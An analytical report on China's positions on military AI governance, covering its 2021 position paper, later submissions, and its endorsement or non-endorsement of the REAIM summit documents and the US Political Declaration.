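# China's position on the REAIM summits, the Seoul Blueprint and military AI governance at the United Nations

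## China's own proposals: the 2021 position paper and the 2023 initiative

Military artificial intelligence is any use of AI by armed forces, in weapons or elsewhere. China has proposed international rules for it since 2021. Since 2023, it has also had to decide several times whether to endorse texts that other governments promoted. It endorsed the document of a summit in The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse those of the next two summits. China's own proposals set out what it wanted from such rules, and the earliest predates the summits.

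### What military AI covers, and where states discuss it

Public debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. They are a small part of military AI, and a rule about them would not cover most other uses. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also lists decision support for military operations, counter-piracy, counter-terrorism and border security. Governments named many more uses in replies collected in the Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), including sifting surveillance data, detecting intrusions into computer networks, predicting when equipment will need repair, and training soldiers. Several governments also worried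 about AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons.

States discuss the subject in three main places. The oldest is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons there since 2017 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. A new protocol would legally bind the states that joined it, but the members have not agreed on one. At the review conference of November 2026, Russia refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), and the members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains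 open.

Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are non-binding recommendations. Resolutions on military AI go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The Assembly first took up military AI as a whole in December 2024, with resolution 79/239, which China supported. Until then, multilateral talks had dealt only with autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls these weapons "an important yet narrow field of application" of military AI.

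The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, take place outside the UN. Each has produced a political document that governments can endorse without taking on any legal duty. A government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it, but it cannot stop others from doing so.

### The 2021 position paper

Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the position paper on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Li described it as China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. China had already supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons in December 2016, as Lawfare noted. The 2021 paper is wider in scope and softer in form, and it does not contain the word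 "autonomous". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). It is under a thousand words long and groups its proposals under eight headings.

Under "strategic security" and "military policies", China made demands about power between states. Countries, "especially major countries", should be "prudent and responsible" with military AI and "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". They should never use it to start a war or "pursue hegemony", and China opposes any use of a lead in AI against another country's sovereignty or territory. Li was blunter in the accompanying speech. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quoted his call for restraint by "great powers" in developing AI weapon systems. Neither the paper nor the quoted remarks name the United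 States, though Lawfare had recorded Beijing's repeated complaints about American "cyber hegemonism". No one could test compliance with these demands, because China did not define when an advantage becomes absolute. A country that is behind would also give up very little by accepting them. In the same passage, China accepts that countries will go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence.

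Four other headings concern how armed forces build and use the technology:

- Under "law and ethics", new weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and countries should try to reduce collateral casualties. They should also observe "national or regional ethical norms", which leaves the ethical standard to each country or region.
- Under "technological security", weapon systems "must be under human control". Countries must make efforts to ensure that a human can suspend them at any time, and should restrict the military use of AI data.
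- Under "research and development", countries should exercise self-restraint, keep humans interacting with a weapon throughout its life cycle, train operators and treat the human as "the final subject of responsibility".
- Under "risk management and control", countries should adopt "tiered and categorized regulation", limit proliferation and avoid fielding technologies too early where the consequences could be serious. China did not say what the tiers are.

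These are the parts of the paper that could change what an army does. The paper requires human control without qualification, but calls only for efforts towards the ability to suspend a weapon.

Under "rules-making", China called for multilateralism and a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus, but the paper does not name the United Nations. China welcomed technology enterprises, research institutes, social organisations and individuals into governance, and asked countries to strengthen communication with companies and technical communities. States would consult these groups and then write the rules themselves. China gave little attention to the firms that build much of the technology and proposed no duties for them.

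Under the last heading, "international cooperation", China asked developed countries to help developing ones with governance. It also made a demand about trade, objecting to "overstretching the notion of national security" and calling for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. That language fits export controls and investment bans. Three days before Li spoke, the US Treasury had sanctioned SenseTime, China's largest AI company, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. American companies had needed a licence to export technology to SenseTime since 2019. Washington was therefore unlikely to accept the whole paper, whatever it thought of the rest, because that would have meant taking a position on export controls as well as on human control of weapons.

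### The charge that it restricts nothing

China's paper does not define any prohibited weapon. It also proposes no means of verification, such as inspections, reporting or a body to hear one state's complaints about another, so each country would judge its own compliance.

*China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), published in The Next Web two weeks after the submission, called the proposal "gibberish" because China had not mentioned restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. Megha Pardhi, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in India, wrote in Asia Times that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power and that the caveats might make the proposal meaningless. Pardhi's most practical objection was that a restriction on the military use of data is hard to apply, because an army can use a model trained on civilian data.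 Pardhi also guessed at China's motives, including a fear that it could not catch up, but gave no evidence for them. The Asia Times article did credit China with taking the lead in shaping the discussion.

Some of this goes too far, because The Next Web quoted the passage on law and ethics but ignored the sentence on human control. A weapon that no one could control would plainly breach that sentence, even without a list of banned types. But China did not define "human control". In the same issue that summarised the position paper, CNA described an article in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) newspaper on training officers to command with AI. The article predicted that machines would take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans would keep the planning, the final decisions and "top-level control". A newspaper article is not policy, but an officer who held that view could accept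 the position paper without changing any plans.

China later partly filled the first gap with its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which named five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon and suggested a legal ban on weapons that have all five. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako considers this definition so narrow that it excludes a wide range of emerging systems, many of them Chinese. The 2022 paper answers the complaint that China would not ban any weapons, but it does not dispel the suspicion that China would ban only those it does not want.

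The proposal's lack of verification is a weakness, but it does not distinguish China's position from that of its rivals. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including China, must review the legality of new weapons. Mako finds that China reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers disclose similarly little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

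### One sentence in 2023, a fuller text in 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It sets out principles for AI in general, and only one sentence of the text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), covers military use. That sentence states that all countries, "especially major countries", should take "a prudent and responsible attitude" when they research, develop and apply AI for military purposes. It closes a paragraph on developing AI for good, just after a call to keep the technology from terrorists and criminal groups. Mako overstates the text in writing that the initiative stresses human oversight in military applications. The demand that AI remain under human control is in a separate paragraph about organisations that develop AI of any kind.

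A longer Chinese text on military AI followed in April 2025, in reply to Resolution 79/239, which had asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views on the subject, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues counted replies from 31 member states, including China. China's reply, which the ministry published as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), cites and draws on both the 2021 paper and the 2023 initiative.

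| | 2021 position paper | 2023 initiative | April 2025 submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prudent and responsible" military use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No pursuit of absolute military advantage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human control | Of weapon systems | Of AI in general | Of weapon systems |
| Ability to suspend a weapon at any time | Yes | No | No |
| Humans bear final responsibility | Yes | No | Yes |
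| Tiered regulation | For military AI | For AI in general | For military AI |
| Agile governance and risk-based testing | No | For AI in general | For military AI |
| Objection to technology barriers | Yes | Yes | Only a caution against hindering innovation and peaceful uses |
| Role for companies and institutes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| United Nations | Not named | Setting for talks on a new AI institution | To fulfil its "due role" |

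China's additions in 2025 come largely from the 2023 initiative and its vocabulary for civilian AI. In the initiative, a "people-centered approach" meant developing AI to increase human wellbeing. In 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made it a military principle that combines human responsibility and human control of weapons, both taken from the 2021 paper, with respect for human dignity and human rights, which the 2021 paper had not mentioned. The ministry used "agile governance" to mean assessing risks in advance, training personnel and responding quickly, without holding back innovation. It also proposed a testing system "based on AI risk levels", wording it had used for AI in general in 2023. That phrase is missing from the English translation in the United Nations report, which mentions only a testing and assessment system. Either the ministry's English text added the phrase or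 the UN's translators dropped it. China did not say in either version which uses carry which risk, or who would do the testing.

China asked less of armed forces in its 2025 submission than in its 2021 paper. The 2021 paper went to a forum on weapons, while the 2025 submission answered a UN inquiry about military AI in the wider sense. The submission omits the earlier demands on suspending a weapon, self-restraint in research, premature fielding and the military use of data, the last of which Pardhi had called impractical. The resolution's wider focus may explain why China left out suspension, which matters most for autonomous weapons. It does not explain the other omissions, since a targeting aid or a command system can also enter service too early.

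China has not withdrawn the earlier text. In a working paper for the CCW that November, China (2025) cited it again and called the CCW the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons. The same month, the government published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), with a chapter on security governance in emerging fields. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), the white paper says humans must remain the ultimate decision-makers in war. The institution regards this commitment as responsible only on paper. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, repeated the "prudent and responsible" formula in the Security Council in September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also said that China opposes using such weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate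 attacks on civilians, and that humans must always make the final decision.

China's appeals to the UN do not rule out other forums. Egypt, by contrast, asked for a "single-track" process under UN auspices in its reply to the Secretary-General and warned against competing initiatives. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported the UN's "due role" and, in the same sentence, welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties". Fu went further in 2026 and called for the UN to be the main channel of global AI governance, which still leaves room for others. On that wording, China could endorse the product of a summit outside the UN if it judged the summit inclusive enough.

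## The Hague, 2023: China endorses the Call to Action but not the US declaration

On 16 February 2023, at the close of the first REAIM summit, China endorsed the Call to Action alongside the United States. The US State Department published its own text, the US Political Declaration, at the same summit and invited other states to endorse it, but China did not.

### What the Call to Action asks

The summit in The Hague drew some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points. In the first sixteen, the endorsers mostly acknowledge that AI brings opportunities and risks, that no one can foresee all its effects, and that soldiers need to understand the systems they use. The other nine, under the heading "Our call to action", contain the requests. Endorsers "invite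 states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles", encourage them to train people and share good practice, and call on companies to promote responsible use. In this part, they commit themselves only to "continuing the global dialogue".

An earlier point comes closer to a rule for armies, saying that endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use AI. This is a promise of effort about who answers for a decision, so a commander could let a machine choose a target and still be accountable for the result. The Call to Action does not contain the words "weapon" or "nuclear". It sets no testing standards, deadlines or reporting duties, and a government would not breach it by never writing a national strategy.

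Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, complained that states could now develop military AI "in any way they see fit" if they called it responsible, according to CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). In DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the 2023 meeting as "more about creating shared understanding".

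Endorsing the Call to Action carried little risk for China because the text required almost nothing of its armed forces. It overlaps with parts of China's 2021 position paper, such as human responsibility and the warning about fielding systems too early, but leaves out China's main political demands, which are aimed at stronger rivals.

### China's endorsement and its speech to the summit

The Dutch government's official list names 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action, including China and the United States. Reuters reported more than 60 at the time. Every permanent member of the Security Council endorsed it except Russia, which was not invited, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa are not on the list.

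Some news reports from 2026 wrongly state that China did not endorse the Call. One is a Reuters story, published by Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which says that about 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the summits in The Hague and Seoul. That is true only of Seoul. The Dutch list of endorsing countries includes China, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, reports the endorsement correctly. A reader who relied on the Reuters story would think that China had refused every REAIM document and would miss the change after 2023.

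Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the delegation and spoke on the summit's last day. Countries should "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", Tan told the meeting, in the words that CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted. The fullest account is Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, from a Shanghai news site. According to that report, Tan also:

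- called for the UN to be "the main channel" of global AI governance;
- asked for a stronger voice for developing countries;
- opposed "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

Tan called the UN the main channel on the same day that China endorsed the Call to Action, which was not a UN document. China's preference for the UN therefore cannot by itself explain why it declined to endorse other texts.

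### The US Political Declaration and its two versions

The State Department's arms control bureau released the US Political Declaration on 16 February (DefenseScoop, *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*). Much of it came from existing American policy. The American Journal of International Law article traces it to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI and to similar principles from NATO. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who worked on the declaration, credits it to State and Defense Department officials "along with allies and partners" in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023).

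The February version had twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The final November version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures. States should review the legality of their systems, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications, and reduce unintended bias. They should also train the people who use AI, give each system a well-defined use, and test it throughout its life. The measures are followed by six undertakings: endorsing states "will" carry out the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, support other efforts, keep talking to one another, and promote the measures abroad.

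One of the two practices missing from the November text concerned nuclear weapons. In February the United States had asked states to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on using them. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the omission to Washington's own partners, explaining that many of the states joining the declaration did not want to appear to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. The other missing practice was a promise of continued discussion. The drafters moved it into the undertakings without its reference to exports of military AI, although Depp reports it as abandoned.

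Smaller changes strengthened some passages and weakened others. The November version added a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, and called for development methods to be transparent as well as auditable. But it dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Human Rights Watch had challenged the United States to define. It also loosened the passage on stopping a system that misbehaves. Under the February version, states were to build systems that could be disengaged or deactivated, but the November version listed this ability as one example of an appropriate safeguard.

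The US declaration is not legally binding and exposes little to outsiders. Steene and Jenks note that only a country's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems, so China could have endorsed the declaration without admitting foreign inspectors.

No other state had publicly endorsed the February version. Steene and Jenks count 32 endorsing states when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements of the new text on 1 November. By March 2024 there were 54, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin on the endorsers' first full meeting. At that meeting, the endorsers planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

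### How the two documents differ

| | Call to Action | US Political Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments agreed it at a Dutch and South Korean summit | The United States drafted it, then revised it to win endorsements |
| Who can join | States, companies, universities and others | States |
| Endorsing states | 57 | 54 by March 2024 |
| Typical wording | "We invite", "we encourage" | "States should"; endorsing states "will" |
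| Testing | A warning about adopting AI without enough of it | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life |
| Stopping a faulty system | Not mentioned | An example of a safeguard |
| Publicity | Encourages sharing of good practice | Endorsers publish their commitment and some information on carrying it out |
| Follow-up | Dialogue open to all | Talks among endorsing states, which can add measures |

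The declaration is much more specific than the Call, but a good deal of it overlaps with China's 2021 paper. China had asked for more on the ability to suspend a weapon than the United States did in November 2023.

Any state could endorse the declaration, and Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official who presented it in The Hague, said the United States was "open to engagement with any country". A state that endorsed it would join a text that Washington had started, take part in follow-up meetings that Washington convened, and promise to promote the measures to others. For China this would have meant promoting an American document while telling the UN that rules should come from broad consensus. The promise to release information may also have been unwelcome, given China's secrecy about its weapons reviews.

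These reasons are plausible, but the Hague record does not show which of them influenced China. The two documents differ in authorship, detail and follow-up, so China could have objected to any of the three. The nuclear sentence might have kept China from endorsing the US declaration in February, but this is a weaker explanation because the sentence was gone by November and China still did not endorse. A sentence on the same subject returned in the Seoul Blueprint. Countries that are not US rivals also stayed out. Depp noted in March 2024 that Norway, a NATO member, had not joined, and neither had India, Pakistan or Israel.

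### What China has said about American rule-making

Tan's remarks, as CGTN and Shine reported them, state general principles and do not mention the US Political Declaration. The 2025 submission by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not name it either, though its call for frameworks based on "broad participation and extensive consensus" implies a standard that a US-led text would not easily meet.

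Chinese scholars have been more direct about motive. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report from Tsinghua University's security studies centre that comments on the Hague summit, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) argue that the United States, Europe and other developed countries use "soft rules", meaning non-binding ones such as codes of good practice, to build their own advantage. This argument does not explain China's conduct well, because China endorsed the Call to Action, which is also a soft rule from a European host.

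The charge that Washington writes rules in small circles better fits the difference between the two documents. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a 2026 argument by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, that the United States does not want to shape standards with countries such as China at the UN and prefers exclusive "small-circle" rules within its alliances. Jin was explaining why the United States had declined that year's REAIM document, not the 2023 declaration. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the 2026 summit, which Geopolitechs also reproduces, does not contain the phrase "small-circle".

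The phrase "small circle" only partly describes the 2023 declaration. The United States wrote the first version with its partners and based it on Pentagon and NATO principles. But Jenkins's invitation excluded no one, and the endorsers soon included Libya and the Dominican Republic as well as American allies.

In *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* (South China Morning Post, November 2023), Wang cited foreign analysts who suggested a less flattering reason, that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. This is an inference from China's absence. It would be stronger if the declaration had limited those options more, but its measures let each state judge what is appropriate.

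### The American case for a smaller group

The American argument is that a group of willing states could cover all of military AI at once without needing every government to agree. It is based on the record of the UN's own talks in the CCW, where states had not agreed by 2023 on a definition of autonomous weapons or on whether the outcome should be binding. In May 2023 the United States and six other states proposed draft articles there on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but the CCW group did not adopt them.

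In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, presents the declaration as a crucial step towards international standards. In a comment quoted in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Kahn called its measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to" and saw them as a practical path to a binding agreement. States that already test and review their systems in similar ways would have less to settle when negotiating a treaty.

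The United States was partly responsible for the delay it complained of, because it was among the states opposing a binding instrument, which a clear majority in the CCW talks wanted. Campaigners for a treaty suspected that the declaration was a way to avoid one. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, called it "an attempt to radically undermine" the effort to negotiate a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder.

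Depp, who supported the declaration, argued that talking only to states that already agree "does little to change behavior", because it records a norm they already follow. China, the country whose conduct most worried American planners, was outside that group. Depp wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council, which include China, to take up the declaration's sentence on nuclear weapons.

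The smaller group grew quickly, from one public endorser, the United States, in October 2023 to 54 states the following March. But it relied on American officials to keep it going, and the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

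## Seoul 2024 and A Coruña 2026: the two summit documents China did not endorse

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. China sent a delegation, as it had to The Hague, but did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint. In February 2026 it took part in the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, and again declined to endorse the summit document. The Foreign Ministry gave no reason in its accounts of either meeting, so the available explanations come from journalists and analysts.

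### What the Seoul Blueprint added

The Seoul Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has twenty paragraphs and covers several matters that the Call to Action left out. Endorsers single out some applications for "particular policy attention", including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat and AI in cyber operations. They acknowledge the need for "appropriate human involvement" in developing and using military AI, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". They also declare that accountability "can never be transferred to machines", whereas states at The Hague had promised to work towards keeping humans accountable.

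The Blueprint was no stricter on human control than China's own proposals. Its use of the word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much human involvement is enough, whereas China wrote in 2021 that weapon systems "must be under human control".

In the fifth paragraph, endorsers stress the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or terrorist groups. They also call it "especially crucial" that humans stay in control of every step that matters for "informing and executing" a state's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This sentence closely follows the one that the United States had dropped from its Political Declaration the year before. Because it covers "informing" a decision, it applies to the warning and intelligence systems leaders rely on as well as to the launch order.

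The Blueprint does not describe any risk assessment, although Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that it laid out what kind of assessments governments should make (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). Endorsers list risks such as miscalculation and escalation, and encourage legal reviews and "appropriate risk reduction measures". They commit themselves only to continued dialogue, cooperation on capacity-building, and further discussion of measures such as testing protocols. They also state that none of this should hamper research and innovation.

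More than 2,000 people from 96 countries and regions attended the Seoul summit, according to CISS (2024), the security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit document and 30 took part without endorsing it. China, India and Israel were among the 30. The organisers had not invited Russia.

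### What China said in Seoul and afterwards

Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma asked countries to respect one another's security concerns and prevent an arms race, and encouraged them to assess risks and train personnel. The Blueprint also warns of an arms race and mentions training programmes, so the speech does not show what China disliked in the document.

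On 11 September a reporter from Dragon TV, a Chinese broadcaster, asked the Foreign Ministry for details of the summit. The question did not mention the Blueprint. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), shows that Mao pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative and then listed five principles that the delegation had presented:

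- a prudent and responsible attitude;
- AI for good;
- a people-centred approach;
- agile governance;
- multilateralism.

Mao added that other parties had recognised these principles. Mao did not say why China had declined the Blueprint, and no reporter at the briefing asked. Global Times, a state newspaper, complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the matter, but gave no reason either.

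### A Coruña: a more practical text with fewer endorsers

The third summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Government delegations came from 85 countries, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026). Reuters, carried by ThePrint, reported that 35 states had endorsed the summit's declaration on the closing day. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and the list on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. The list includes three states with nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) but not China or the United States. The declaration is the first REAIM document that neither country supported.

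The released version of the Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) goes into much more detail about what an army or ministry should do. Endorsers invite governments to keep audit trails, build testing into procurement, set up incident reporting and train operators before a system enters service. They encourage each government to appoint a national contact, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They also suggest that states arrange visits to centres of excellence, set up crisis communication and share information on how they conduct legal reviews. These exchanges are voluntary, and a state can withhold information for national security reasons.

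| | Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | Pathways to Action, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries attending | 96, including regions | 85 |
| Endorsing states | 61 | 35 at the close, later 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear use | "Especially crucial" | Not mentioned |
| Spread of weapons of mass destruction | AI should not contribute to it | Not mentioned |
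| Human role | "Appropriate" involvement, with measures on control over the use of force | AI decision aids should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Risk assessment | No procedure | Before a system enters use, with regular updates |
| US Political Declaration | Acknowledged by name | Not mentioned |
| United Nations | Notes the CCW talks and a resolution on autonomous weapons | Notes the CCW talks, two resolutions on military AI and the Secretary-General's report |

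Li Chijiang, who holds the same post as Ma, led China's delegation. In the Foreign Ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs reproduces in English, Li presented China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" under the same five principles that Mao had listed. Li said countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapon systems under human control, and support the United Nations in its due role. Li also said China would continue "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, according to its own security needs. It would not enter an arms race and would "maintain policy transparency". The readout does not mention the Pathways to Action.

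Chinese researchers took part in both summits even though China endorsed neither document. CISS ran its own session in Seoul, and its deputy director, Xiao Qian, sat on a panel in A Coruña about confidence-building measures, which the Pathways to Action recommend.

### The nuclear sentence and the Xi–Biden statement

Some press coverage of Seoul treated China's decision as a refusal to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. The headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) did so, as did GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). AFP's headline overstates what the other governments had agreed, since the Blueprint bans nothing. AFP quoted no Chinese official who objected to the nuclear sentence, and the Chinese embassy in Seoul had not replied to its questions.

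On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China is therefore unlikely to have objected to that principle in September.

China could still object to the wording. The leaders' statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul sentence also covers the actions that inform and execute that decision. A government that uses AI to analyse warning data, or wants to keep that option, could accept the leaders' statement and refuse the Seoul sentence. The Seoul text is also multilateral, so other countries could later cite it against China, whereas the leaders' statement was between two presidents. No Chinese official has made either argument in the statements from the summits.

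A Coruña further weakens the nuclear explanation, because the Pathways to Action contain no nuclear sentence and China still declined to endorse them. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states that did not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. However, endorsers also agree to make the principles of the Seoul Blueprint better known among their own companies, so China would have undertaken to promote the 2024 document, including its nuclear sentence. This could have been awkward for China, but it is a much weaker reason to decline than a nuclear sentence in the 2026 document itself.

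China and the United States discussed AI again several times in 2026, under Biden's successor, Donald Trump. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders could reaffirm the commitment and perhaps go further. AsiaNews (2026) reported that the summit ended without any concrete announcement on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both and adds that the two militaries want a memorandum on crisis communication. The list does not mention human control of nuclear weapons.

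The closest thing to a renewal came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, as requiring human involvement only in a "major military operation". Either version would cover a nuclear strike, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons.

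China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not record an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On these accounts, the two governments did not expressly renew the 2024 statement. They may have reached a wider understanding, but so far only the American side has described it.

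### Texts that China did not write

Arthur Herman, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is "always wary" of international agreements that it has not helped to shape. The Hague is a counterexample, since China endorsed a document there that the Dutch and South Korean hosts had sponsored. Herman's argument would need China to have had less influence over the drafting in Seoul than in The Hague, and he did not say whether it did.

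One difference in the Seoul text does support a version of this explanation. The Blueprint acknowledges the US Political Declaration by name and stresses that it and other initiatives should be "synergistic and complementary". China had declined to endorse that declaration and may not have wanted to give it even this recognition. But the Pathways to Action, the A Coruña document, omits the declaration, and the United States did not endorse the document. If American influence had been the main obstacle, China should have found the Pathways to Action easier to accept.

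A related explanation, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, is that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. Chinese officials have repeatedly emphasised the UN. At UN talks on military AI in June 2026, the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, asked for a framework based on consensus and "universal participation", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China also supported resolution 79/239 in December 2024, although REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, had sponsored it. This suggests that China did not object to these two governments as sponsors.

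The timing of the UN process makes it a better explanation for China's decision in A Coruña than in Seoul. By 2026 China could point to a UN process on military AI, but in September 2024 the General Assembly had not yet voted on a resolution on the subject. South Korean officials said in Seoul that they planned to take the subject to the Assembly that autumn, so China may have seen little need to endorse a summit text first. RSIS considers it misleading to blame the UN process for the low number of endorsements in A Coruña, because the REAIM founders sponsored the resolutions as a complement to the summits. But other governments could still treat the UN process as a substitute.

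### Vague principles and freedom to develop

The fullest argument from China is a press commentary, not an official explanation, by Jin Liang in Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", and that the Pathways to Action had no mechanism to offset the lead of countries that developed the technology early. Jin argued that the existing framework could therefore entrench Western dominance and limit what developing countries can do.

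The complaint about vagueness does not fit China's choices, because China endorsed the Call to Action, the vaguest of the three summit documents, and declined the two more specific ones. China also uses the word "responsible" in its own proposals without defining it. The complaint about early leaders is closer to official policy, since Li began with the demand to give up absolute military advantage. But none of the three summit documents contains that demand, so its absence cannot explain why China endorsed only one of them.

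Jin also gave the blunter reason that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs "strategic space" to develop and deploy it. Herman had similarly argued in 2024 that China sees such agreements as attempts to limit its military edge. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports the same suspicion among observers and links it to American restrictions on advanced chips, which make China reluctant to accept anything else that could slow it down. A party newspaper and an American think tank agree on this point, although neither cites a Chinese decision-maker.

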